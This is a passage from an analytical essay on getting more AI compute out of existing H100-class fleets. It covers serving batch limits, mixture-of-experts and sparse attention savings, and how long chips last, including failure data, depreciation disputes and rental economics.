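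Serving many users together raises the total, but memory soon runs out. For every conversation, the chip keeps a cache of intermediate results for all earlier tokens, which attention needs again for each new one. In a model built like Llama 3 70B, the cache takes up about 0.16 MB per token in FP8. A conversation of 4,000 tokens needs 0.66 GB, so the 10 GB left on the H100 hold 15 of them at most. The chip also has to read these caches at every step:

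time per step = (size of the parameters + size of all caches) ÷ memory bandwidth

| H100s sharing the model | Tokens per conversation | Conversations at once | Tokens per second per chip | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very few | 1 | 48 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 4,000 | 15 | 630 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 137 | 2,870 | 20% |
| 2 | 32,000 | 17 | 360 | 2.5% |

Splitting the model between two H100s leaves 90 GB for caches instead of 10 GB. Each chip then generates 4.6 times as many tokens as a chip that holds the whole model alone. An owner can get this gain by rearranging chips already in the fleet. The calculation leaves out working memory and the time the two chips spend exchanging results, so the real gain is smaller.

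Long conversations cancel most of the gain from batching. At 32,000 tokens, a length an AI agent working through a set of files can easily reach, the two chips have room for only 17 conversations. Extra memory would make room for more, but memory bandwidth would still be the limit, because for each new token an H100 needs about 1.6 milliseconds to read one such conversation's 5.2 GB cache and only about 0.1 milliseconds to do the arithmetic.

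Memory bandwidth is fully in use in every row of the table, so a low MFU in serving is weak evidence of waste. Tokens per second per chip, at a speed users accept, is a more useful measure.

### Separating prompts from answers

During prefill, the chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so arithmetic limits the speed. Prefill for a 4,000-token prompt takes the 70-billion-parameter model at least 0.28 seconds on one H100. Decoding, which generates the answer, takes about 0.024 seconds per step. If the same chip does both, each new prompt can delay other users' answers by about 12 decoding steps.

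Operators can avoid this by running prefill and decoding on different chips. NVIDIA's Dynamo software splits the work this way, which lets operators tune each group of chips for its own task, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. Older chips may suit one phase better than the other. The cache has to move from the prefill chips to the decoding chips, but sending 0.66 GB takes only about 13 milliseconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second link. Choosing the size of each group is harder. If users start sending longer prompts, the prefill chips fall behind while the decoding chips run out of work.

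Serving software as a whole has improved quickly. TechBriefly's *nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for blackwell ultra in agentic ai push* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis benchmarks in which throughput per GPU doubled at some response speeds between October 2025 and February 2026. NVIDIA claims a gain of up to five times in four months for fast responses on GB200s. Both results come from favourable settings and combine the effects of many changes, so they give only a loose upper limit on the gain from separating the phases.

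### Reinforcement learning

Like serving, reinforcement learning has low utilization, because the model has to generate answers before it can learn from them. If a run spends 70% of its time generating at an MFU of 5% and 30% training at 35%, its average MFU is 14%. Shifting chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning will therefore lower a company's fleet-wide MFU, even if the company manages both equally well.

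Answers of unequal length lower utilization further. For example, a chip might generate 16 answers at once, of which 15 need 2,000 tokens each and one needs 10,000. In the simplest, synchronous method, training waits for the last answer. The chip then spends four-fifths of its steps on a single answer, and each of those steps takes nearly as long as a step for all 16. On average, it generates four tokens per step.

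Asynchronous reinforcement learning starts a new answer as soon as one finishes, while other chips train on the finished ones. In the example, this keeps all 16 places full and makes generation four times as fast. If generation took 70% of the time before, the whole run becomes:

1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 4) ≈ 2.1 times as fast

That is a calculated limit for one very uneven batch, and a measured gain would depend on how much the answers differ in length. Quality also suffers, because some answers come from an older version of the model than the one in training and are less informative about its current mistakes. A larger gap between the versions keeps the chips busier but lowers the capability gained per operation.

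### Filling quiet hours

A company that serves users needs enough chips for its busiest hour, so it has spare chips the rest of the day. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, writes that demand for Anthropic's models seemed to peak when Europeans and Americans were at work at the same time. Anthropic responded by counting usage between 1 and 7 p.m. GMT more heavily towards subscribers' limits, to shift some of it to quieter hours.

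The other remedy is to run other work on the spare chips. Suppose serving has half of a fleet, as at OpenAI in 2025, and average demand is 60% of the peak. One-fifth of the fleet's chip-hours are then free. Research, which has the other half, would gain 40% more chip-hours if it could use all of them.

A large pretraining run is poorly suited to filling these gaps because it needs thousands of well-connected chips and loses time at each restart, roughly an hour in Reflection AI's case. Small experiments fit better, and so does generating answers for reinforcement learning, which can run on the same serving software and stop within minutes when users return. The 40% is again an upper limit, since switching takes time and operators need some spare capacity for sudden demand.

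### Moving chips between companies

A developer can also take over chips that someone else is using. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates of how much compute the five largest developers had in December 2025. The last column is based on an assumed world total of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
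| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five developers used about 38% of the world's total. If chips take two quarters to install instead of one, the total was only 12 million and their share was about half. Epoch AI concludes that their share was probably under half. The rest went to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and other uses such as the systems that choose posts and advertisements on Meta's platforms. Even if the five had taken over all of these chips, their compute would have grown only 2.6-fold, about as much as the world's total grows in a year.

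Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 is the largest well-documented case. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced access to more than 220,000 GPUs within the month. The same day, the company doubled some usage limits for its coding tool and ended the tool's peak-hour restriction for individual subscribers. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* puts the full contract, which includes part of Colossus 2, at about 325,000 GPUs for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $5.30 per GPU-hour. After the first three months, either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could lose this compute much faster than it would lose a gain from better software.

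Colossus 1 alone, at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, added a quarter to the computing capacity Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The lease is a gain for the world only if Anthropic gets more from these chips than xAI did.

Some evidence suggests it does. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link the site to its other data centres. Colossus 1 contains H100s, H200s and GB200s, and in a training run across all of them, the fast chips would have to wait for the slow ones. Anthropic said the new capacity would benefit its subscribers. Serving models to them requires only small groups of chips to work together, so each group can run at its own speed. A low MFU would not settle the question, because serving has a low MFU even when it goes well.

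The lease has little effect worldwide. Colossus 1 held less than 2% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. Even if all its chips had been idle before the lease, using them would have added about as much computing power as a week of the world fleet's growth.

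## Sparse architectures

Shorter number formats and better utilization let chips perform more operations. A company can also use a sparse model, which needs fewer operations per token. For each token, a mixture-of-experts model skips most of its parameters, and a model with sparse attention skips most of the earlier text. Estimates of the training savings from mixture-of-experts models range from a factor of two to more than seven, compared with dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Old chips save less because they have little memory for the idle experts and slow links between servers.

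"Sparsity" has two other meanings that are easy to confuse with this one. NVIDIA's doubled ratings "with sparsity" assume the 2:4 pattern, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Ordinary training doesn't produce this pattern, so developers have to force half of the weights to zero and then recover the lost accuracy. Pruning permanently removes weights from a trained model, sometimes in the 2:4 pattern, and leaves a smaller model that uses the same weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model keeps all its weights and uses a different selection of them for each token.

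### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward network with many parallel ones, the experts. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, a study from Amazon, describe a design close to that of DeepSeek-V3. It handles each token in five steps:

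1. The router, a small matrix that training adjusts along with the rest of the model, gives every expert a score between 0 and 1.
2. The program adds a bias to each score, which is higher for experts that have recently received too few tokens.
3. It picks the K experts with the highest adjusted scores.
4. Those experts process the token, and so does a shared expert that processes every token.
5. The program adds up the results, weighting each chosen expert by its original score divided by the sum of the chosen scores.

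Suppose four experts score 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and the layer uses two of them. If the expert scoring 0.6 has been overloaded and has a bias of −0.2, its adjusted score is 0.4, and the expert scoring 0.5 takes its place. The bias affects only which experts the program chooses. The weights still come from the original scores, so they are 0.8 ÷ 1.3, or 0.62, and 0.5 ÷ 1.3, or 0.38.

Without balancing, a few experts would receive most of the tokens, improve fastest and attract still more. All the other chips would have to wait for the ones holding these experts, and the neglected experts would waste memory. To prevent this, the program raises the bias of underused experts and lowers that of overloaded ones after every training step. Sarkar and colleagues also add randomness to the choice, so that experts just below the cut-off are also trained. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V3's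 successors, which replace the scores in the first few layers with a fixed rule that assigns experts according to the token's identity.

### Measuring the gain

DeepSeek-V3 uses only 5.5% of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so training it takes about 222 billion operations per token. A dense model of the same size would take about 4 trillion, 18 times as many. But 18 overstates the gain, because the dense model would also be better. A fair comparison holds quality constant:

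efficiency leverage = operations a dense model needs ÷ operations a sparse model needs to reach the same loss

This definition comes from *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for which Ant Group's Ling team trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the team kept the computation per token fixed and added experts, so the share of active experts fell from 100% to 0.8%. The loss kept falling throughout this range. Splitting the experts into smaller ones also helped, but only up to a point.

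The team fitted a formula to the results, which simplifies to:

leverage ≈ (A + 0.016)^(1.23 − 0.076 × log₁₀ C − 0.117 × log₂ G + 0.0167 × (log₂ G)²)

A is the share of experts that are active, C is the number of training operations, and G is the granularity, which is twice the model's width divided by the width of one expert. The best granularity is about 12, which gives these values:

| Active experts | 10²⁰ operations | 10²² operations | 10²⁴ operations |
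|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 3.1% | 4.6 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| 0.8% | 6.3 | 11.2 | 19.7 |

Only the first column lies within the range of the experiments, which went up to 3 × 10²⁰ operations. To test the formula further out, Tian and colleagues trained a sparse model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense one with 6.1 billion. They trained both on the same trillion tokens, so the sparse model needed about 5 × 10²¹ operations and the dense one more than seven times as many. Their final losses differed by less than 0.01, and the sparse model had the higher average test score, 45.5 against 44.0. It was much better on one coding test (51.8 against 35.4) but much worse on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (35.7 against 48.0).

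The sevenfold saving is only in operations. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* compares chip-hours. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million hours on H800s, while Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B took about 30.84 million on H100s, 11 times as many. Llama also has 11 times as many active parameters, and both models trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. But DeepSeek-V3 also used eight-bit arithmetic, more compact attention and different training data, so sparsity doesn't fully explain how well it performed after so few hours of training.

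### Why estimates of the gain differ

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated that mixture-of-experts models yield at most a twofold gain. They based this on earlier papers rather than their own tests, and several of those papers found that a sparse model needs about half the compute of a dense one. They covered methods up to 2023 and noted that newer ways of choosing the number of experts may yield gains that grow with scale.

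Some of the gap comes from how studies divide compute between model size and training data. By Tian and colleagues' formulas, the best sparse model for a budget of 10²² operations does 44% less computation per token than the best dense model and trains on 80% more tokens. A study that gives both models the dense model's token count therefore undertrains the sparse one. A reader raised this objection to the factor of two in a comment on MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which summarizes the work of Gundlach and colleagues. The Ling team's test also used equal token counts, but it trained both models on a trillion tokens, three to four times the optimum for each, so neither had an obvious advantage.

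Scale matters as well. In the Ling team's formula, each tenfold increase in compute raises the leverage by about a quarter when 3.1% of the experts are active. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also classes mixture of experts among the advances that depend on compute. Whether the gain keeps growing depends on how loss falls as training grows:

loss above the minimum = constant ÷ compute^exponent

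Sparsity saves the same factor at every scale if it changes only the constant, but the saving grows without limit if it raises the exponent. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical study, finds conditions under which more experts mainly change the constant. I would therefore treat the 10²⁴ column of the table as a guess, since it extrapolates more than 3,000-fold from the experiments.

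The choice of baseline can even determine whether efficiency appears to improve at all. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The series appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token after another. But it stays twice as efficient as modern dense models, so the yearly improvement over that baseline is zero. The advantage over LSTMs grows only because LSTMs benefit less from extra compute.

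The gain from a sparse architecture can depend on the size of the training run, which matters for a company that can't buy chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up figures, in which mixture of experts gives a gain of 1.1 times at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times at 10²⁵. A company that adopts the method and then scales up its training gets a larger gain, but it needs new chips to do so. A company whose training runs stay the same size keeps its initial gain.

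Davidson also shows how to measure the gain for a fixed fleet, again with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the gain at the larger scale is a factor of 3.3. If the company uses the new methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, so the gain for a fixed fleet is 2.5. Davidson expects the difference to be small in practice, because he thinks companies compare their methods every few months, before compute has grown much.

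*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a more hopeful interpretation for companies with a fixed number of accelerators. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If so, companies that expect their compute to stay flat could look for methods that work best at their scale.

### Storing every expert

A mixture-of-experts model saves operations but not memory, since any expert may be needed for the next token. In August 2026 Qwen, Alibaba's model team, released the weights of Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion for each token. In FP8, at one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2,400 GB, enough to fill 30 H100s. Storing them in NVFP4 would still take 17. vLLM's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, a guide to running the model with the open-source program vLLM, gives a command for 16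 GPUs in two servers. In FP8, each of those GPUs would have to hold 150 GB of weights, which is more than even an H200 can hold.

Training needs far more memory, but this is less of a problem because large runs use thousands of chips anyway. With the usual optimizer, the weights, gradients and running averages take up about 16 bytes per parameter. For Qwen3.8 that would be 38 TB, or the entire memory of 480 H100s.

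Serving suffers more, because it has to read the experts from memory again for every token. A single token uses 10 of the 512 experts in each layer, plus the shared one. But tokens from different conversations use different experts, so with about 100 conversations, each step uses about 87% of the experts in each layer. The program therefore reads nearly the whole model at each step, as it would with a dense one.

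Qwen3.8 could run on 32 H100s in four servers. This would leave 160 GB for caches, enough for about 100 conversations of 32,000 tokens. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, each chip would generate about 160 tokens per second, only 13% more than with a dense model of the same total size. With 64 H100s, there would be room for about 1,800 conversations, and each chip would generate about 1,200 tokens per second. Both figures leave out working memory and communication. Companies that serve large sparse models on Hopper chips should therefore spread each copy over many more chips than are needed to hold the weights, as long as they have enough users to fill them.

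Even then, the arithmetic units would be mostly idle. The H100's break-even point of about 295 tokens applies to each expert separately. If each token uses 10 of 512 experts, an expert receives about one token in 51, so the chips have to process about 15,000 tokens together to break even. Epoch AI finds that mixture-of-experts models are therefore cheaper to run than dense models with the same total size, but more expensive than dense models with the same number of active parameters.

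### Moving tokens between chips

*DeepSeek-V4* works out how fast the links between chips need to be to hide the traffic to and from the experts behind computation. If h is the width of the model and d the width of one expert, each visit to an expert takes 6 × h × d operations. The program sends h numbers in FP8 on the way there and h numbers in BF16 on the way back, or 3 × h bytes. The ratio is therefore:

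operations per byte sent = 6 × h × d ÷ (3 × h) = 2 × d

The experts of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two models, are 3,072 numbers wide, which gives 6,144 operations per byte. An H100 computing at its full FP8 rate would need links of about 320 GB per second. The links inside an H100 server are faster than this, but the usual link between servers carries only 50 GB per second. If all the experts are on other servers, that link supports about 307 TFLOP/s of expert computation, or 31% of the chip's BF16 peak. Smaller experts improve the model per operation but need faster networks. Qwen3.8's experts are 2,048 numbers wide, so the same link supports 205 TFLOP/s.

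Software can hide more of the traffic. DeepSeek's program divides the experts into groups and computes with one group while the tokens for the next are arriving. This made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with strong programs that lack such overlap, and up to 1.96 times as fast for small batches such as those in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek has published the code for NVIDIA's chips. Sending activations in four bits, as Zhang and colleagues did on Hopper GPUs, reduces the traffic itself.

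Sarkar and colleagues looked for the best trade-off between these overheads and the savings. They fitted a scaling law to models with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and combined it with a program that predicts MFU from measurements on B200 GPUs. With a fixed number of operations, the sparsest model they allowed always had the lowest loss. But on 512 B200s, that model took 1.70 times as long per operation as the least sparse one. Dividing the experts as finely as possible multiplied the time per operation by up to 2.66.

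With a fixed number of chip-hours, the best design was therefore less sparse. The optimal design under the scaling law, with 98.5% of its parameters inactive, would not finish its planned training in five days on 32 B200s, but designs with up to 96% inactive would. When the training was shortened to fit, the sparsest design had a loss 0.031 higher than the best one. That is about 2% of the total loss, equivalent to losing a third of the compute by the rule of thumb used for FP8.

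To get the real gain in training speed, a company has to correct the leverage for utilization:

real gain = leverage × MFU of the sparse model ÷ MFU of the dense model

The ceilings suggested above for Hopper chips are about 37% for sparse models and 50% for dense ones. At those ceilings, a sparse model with a leverage of 7.2 still trains more than five times as fast as a dense one. With a leverage of only 2, it trains 1.5 times as fast. Even that gain equals about five months of growth in the world's fleet, if the fleet grows 2.5-fold a year.

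### Sparse attention

In ordinary attention, each token is compared with every earlier token, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. In a model built like Llama 3 70B, attention adds about 8% to the computation done with the parameters when 4,000 tokens come before the current one. The two are equal at about 53,000 tokens, and at a million tokens attention takes 19 times as much computation as the parameters. Sparse attention therefore saves little computation in pretraining on short documents but a great deal for AI agents that work through large collections of files.

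DeepSeek introduced DeepSeek Sparse Attention in 2025 with its model V3.2. A small additional network, the lightning indexer, gives each earlier position a rough score, and the model performs full attention only on the highest-scoring positions. The indexer scans the whole text, so the work still grows with length, but much more slowly.

DeepSeek-V4 adds compression and alternates between two kinds of layers. Some layers merge every few tokens into one entry, and an indexer then selects the most relevant entries. The others merge every 128 tokens into one entry and read all the entries. Both kinds also read the most recent tokens uncompressed. In the smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 21 layers select 512 entries each and 20 use the 128-to-1 compression, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). For a text of a million tokens, a layer reads either 512 or about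 7,800 compressed entries instead of a million tokens.

| Model | Stored parameters | Active parameters | Operations per token, relative to V3.2 | Cache, relative to V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 27% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 10% | 7% |

These are DeepSeek's own estimates for a text of a million tokens. V3.2 already used sparse attention, so the savings over ordinary attention are larger. *DeepSeek-V4* puts the cache at about 2% of what a common form of ordinary attention needs in BF16. Part of the saving comes from shorter number formats, so adding all of it to the gains from four-bit and eight-bit numbers would count that part twice.

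Selection reduces how much of the cache a chip reads, but the whole cache has to stay available because any position might be needed next. Compression reduces reading and also frees memory. In the earlier example, two H100s served 17 conversations of 32,000 tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model, and each chip generated 360 tokens per second. If the chips read only 2,048 selected positions for each new token, each would generate about 750 tokens per second, not counting the indexer's work. If compression instead shrank the cache to a tenth of its size, ten times as many conversations would fit, and each chip would generate about 3,600 tokens per second.

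Owners of chips with little memory can also move part of the cache to the host computer's memory. *LeanSparse* (2026) describes a serving program for DeepSeek-V4-Flash that keeps the indexer's data on the GPU and the rest of the selectable cache in host memory. The GPU fetches only the entries it selects. This would be impractical with ordinary attention, which reads the entire cache for every token.

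Developers are still changing these designs quickly. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* tested a method in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash specifies which parts of a text it needs, so that the indexer scans only those. Accuracy on a small test of questions about 15 sources rose from 79.1% to 82.1%. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses a revised form of the compressed attention in 38 of its 40 layers.

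Qwen3.8 instead uses linear attention in three of every four layers. These layers keep a fixed-size summary rather than a growing cache. Based on the model's published dimensions, the cache for the remaining layers takes about 0.047 MB per token in FP8, less than a third of Llama 3 70B's, although Qwen3.8 is 34 times as large.

A model has to learn to work with the positions that sparse attention selects, so a company can't switch sparse attention on in an existing model without further training. The company has to train the model with sparse attention or adopt an open model that already uses it.

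### Does more sparsity still pay?

Leading open models already use only a small share of their parameters for each token.

| Model | Stored parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 10% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
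| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many stored parameters as DeepSeek-V3 but only a third more active parameters. Zhang and colleagues call mixture of experts a dominant approach to efficient scaling, so most leading developers have probably already switched from dense models and can't gain from switching again.

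The small Qwen model is the most interesting one for owners of older chips. Alibaba Cloud says it rivals Qwen3.5-27B, a dense model with nine times as many active parameters. The sparse model is also newer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity. Its weights take only 35 GB in FP8, so they fit on a single H100, which avoids both the memory problem and the traffic between chips.

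Adding experts still saves operations, but less than it used to. If Qwen doubled the number of experts in Qwen3.8 to 1,024 and kept the number of active ones the same, the model would, by the Ling team's formula, reach the same loss with 19% fewer operations at a compute budget of 10²² operations and 23% fewer at 10²⁴. The larger saving is equivalent to a little over three months of growth in the world's fleet. But the weights would fill about 60 H100s instead of 30, and if each operation took 30% longer, that would cancel even the larger saving. Microsoft AI still benefited from moving to 512 experts, but it trained on GB200s, which have more memory and faster links than H100s. For a Hopper fleet, going much beyond the sparsity of today's leading models probably isn't worthwhile.

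## How long H100-class chips stay in service

A chip's life can mean four things. Its physical life ends when it breaks beyond repair. Its software-supported life ends when new versions of the programs it needs no longer run on it, or when cloud companies stop offering it. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner's books spread its purchase price. Its economic life ends when another use of its power and space would earn or achieve more. Estimates for the H100 range from one year to nine, largely because people treat evidence about one of these lives as evidence about another.

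### How often H100s break

TrendForce (2024) passed on an estimate that about 9% of H100s fail in a year and 27% within three years. The estimate rests on Meta's account of training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the stops and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 72. Scaled up to a year, that gives:

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9%

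The arithmetic is correct, but it is based on the number of interrupted jobs. Zeoli (2026) points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that this is a poor measure of how many chips Meta had to replace, since most memory errors end with a repair and a restart. One bad chip can also interrupt a job several times.

The memory stores check bits alongside the data, which let the chip correct one flipped bit but only detect two. When two bits flip, the job usually crashes. The chip then marks the faulty row of memory and replaces it with a spare at the next reset. This repair can be slow because operators must first clear all jobs from the server. In one case the chip survived, but the server was out of use for 19 hours.

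That case comes from Delta, a university supercomputer in Illinois run by the National Center for Supercomputing Applications. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) tracked its chips. Delta's H100s are a version with 96 GB of memory, packaged with a CPU.

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 448 | 608 |
| Days of observation | 895 | 146 |
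| Uncorrectable memory errors | 34 | 24 |
| Memory errors per 100 chips per year | 3.1 | 9.9 |
| Chips replaced | 4 | 2 |
| Replacements per 100 chips per year | 0.36 | 0.82 |

Delta's H100s had about ten memory errors per 100 chips per year, close to the 9% from Meta's run. But Delta's operators replaced fewer than one chip in 100 per year.

The replacement rate for H100s is based on only two replaced chips, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 3% a year. The data therefore don't show that H100s break more often than A100s. There is stronger evidence that H100s have more memory errors. Cui and colleagues suspect this is mainly because H100s have more memory, since the gap is much smaller per gigabyte.

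Even the top of that range is far below 9%. A company that started with 100 H100s and replaced none would have 95 left after six years at Delta's rate, 83 at 3%, and 57 at 9%.

Delta's figures look better than a busy AI company's would, because its H100s were in use only 41% of the time on average and 146 days is too short to show whether chips wear out with age. Older chips give some reassurance on both points. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 V100s, the generation before the A100, at over 80% utilization for five and a half years. According to Zeoli, only 0.4% of them ever had a double-bit memory error.

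The claim that GPUs last one to three years under heavy use goes back to a single 2024 post quoting an unnamed architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, doubts that the architect was using real failure data, because someone who knew the failure rate would probably have given it. Alphabet's head of infrastructure has since said that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs run at full utilization. In February 2026, the head of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, said it had never retired an A100 server. Both companies benefit if investors believe chips last a long time, but their statements are consistent with the measurements.

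Errors reduce a fleet's useful output even when no chip breaks. Cui and colleagues found that servers with H100s were available 99.3% of the time, or down for about ten minutes a day. A large job needs all its servers at once, so they estimate that keeping one running 99.9% of the time would take 5% more servers than the job uses. In an ageing fleet, restarts and spare servers are likely to lower goodput more than dead chips do.

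### When software support ends

Cloud companies have retired three earlier generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips.

| Chip | Launched | Retired | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | 2014 | Azure, 2023 | About 9 years |
| P100 | 2016 | Azure, 2023 | About 7 years |
| P100 | 2016 | Google Cloud, September 2026 | About 10 years |
| V100 | 2017 | Azure, September 2025 | About 8 years |

The 2023 dates come from MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule*, and the later ones from Zeoli. He gives ages of about seven years for the K80 and nine for the P100, probably because he counts from when cloud providers first rented them out.

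According to Zeoli, none of these chips were retired because they had stopped working. The P100's history supports this, since Google kept renting out the chip for three years after Microsoft's Azure dropped it. Retirement is a business decision, and a company that owns its chips can keep them in service longer than a cloud provider would.

Nvidia decides how long to support H100-class chips. Nearly all AI programs for Nvidia's chips depend on CUDA, its programming platform. In August 2025, Nvidia dropped support for the V100's generation with CUDA 13.0, eight years after that generation launched. If Nvidia treats Hopper, the H100's generation, the same way, support will end in about 2030. That date is uncertain because it rests on one precedent, and Nvidia has a reason to support Hopper for longer because far more Hopper chips are in use than chips of the V100's generation.

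After support ends, a chip can keep running the old version of CUDA and any program written for it. But better kernels, serving programs and attention methods arrive as new software, and much of that software soon requires a recent CUDA version. An owner who loses support therefore misses most later efficiency gains.

### The dispute over depreciation

When a company buys a chip, it doesn't subtract the whole price from that year's profit. It spreads the cost over the chip's expected useful life, usually in equal parts:

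yearly depreciation = purchase price ÷ useful life

A $40,000 chip lowers profit by $13,333 a year if its cost is spread evenly over three years, or by $6,667 a year if spread over six. The total is the same, but the longer schedule makes reported profits higher in the early years.

Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, accused the large technology companies of exploiting this. Fortune (2025) reported his estimate that they will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Alpine Macro, a research firm, replied that such fears were overstated.

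Burry's total is plausible if chips last only about three years. Zeoli puts the planned capital spending of the four largest buyers at about $670 billion for 2026. If half of that goes to chips and servers, writing off the $335 billion over six years instead of three lowers yearly depreciation by $56 billion. Over three years, the 2026 purchases alone would nearly produce Burry's total. The argument therefore depends on how long the chips stay useful, which Burry's estimate takes as given.

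The schedules themselves are not much help in finding it.

| Company | Depreciation period for servers |
|---|---|
| Google | 6 years |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years for its equipment |
| Meta | 5.5 years, up from 5 in January 2025 |
| Amazon | 5 years, down from 6 in January 2025 |

theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm, describes the three large clouds as having settled on six years by 2023, before most spending on AI chips, with Amazon's servers now on five. Some smaller companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, such as Nebius and Lambda, use shorter periods. *GPU Useful Life*, an unsigned compilation, reports the *GPU Useful Life* figures for Meta's and Amazon's changes: Meta's added $2.9 billion to its profit, while Amazon shortened its schedule because AI technology was moving faster. Two companies with similar equipment thus moved in opposite directions in the same month.

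The case for a three-year service life often depends on the definition of "obsolete". Fortune (2026) presents an analysis by Brightman, who counts a chip as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers operating costs, depreciation and the cost of capital. By his figures, an H100 made a profit of $36,000 in its second year and a loss of more than $4,400 in its fourth. This test is reasonable for judging whether the purchase was a good investment, but wrong for deciding when to switch the chip off, because the owner has already spent the purchase price and doesn't get it back by stopping. If $6,667 of the yearly cost is depreciation, leaving it out turns the fourth-year loss into a cash surplus of about $2,200.

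The loss looks too large for 2026, even when used to judge the investment. Zeoli's example is an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network. It is rented out for 6,132 hours a year and costs $0.40 an hour to run.

| Year | Cash earned after running costs |
|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 |
| 2 | $17,800 |
| 3 | $14,700 |
| 4 to 6, at $2.35 an hour | About $12,000 a year |

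The chip pays for itself during its second year and earns about $101,000 over six years. To lose $4,400 in its fourth year, it would have to rent for about $1.42 an hour, assuming these running costs, six-year depreciation and a further $4,000 a year for capital. Rents on one-year H100 contracts never fell that low.

Zeoli argues that equal yearly depreciation charges make owners' profits look too high while their fleets are growing. A chip brings in half its revenue in its first two years, but equal charges assume that it earns evenly over its life, and most chips in a growing fleet are young. He calculates that this inflates owners' margins by about ten percentage points, and that the effect will disappear when growth stops, even if every chip lasts six years. Lenders are more cautious and spread loans secured on GPUs over three to five years.

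Depreciation only indirectly affects how much computing a fleet can do, because companies with higher reported profits find it easier to raise money for new chips.

### What the rental market shows

Rents are better evidence of a chip's usefulness than accounting schedules, because customers pay rent for work they want done now. *AI Chip Lifespans*, a post by Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, makes the most detailed argument that rents can't support a service life of five or six years.

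Nvidia had said that old chips are resold to new buyers, so a chip used for training at a leading company would later run finished models, and later still do bulk scientific computing. MBI Deep Dives describes a similar path for an A100 bought in 2021, which moves to fast responses for paying users in 2024 and to cheap bulk work in 2026. It puts the chip's useful life at six or seven years.

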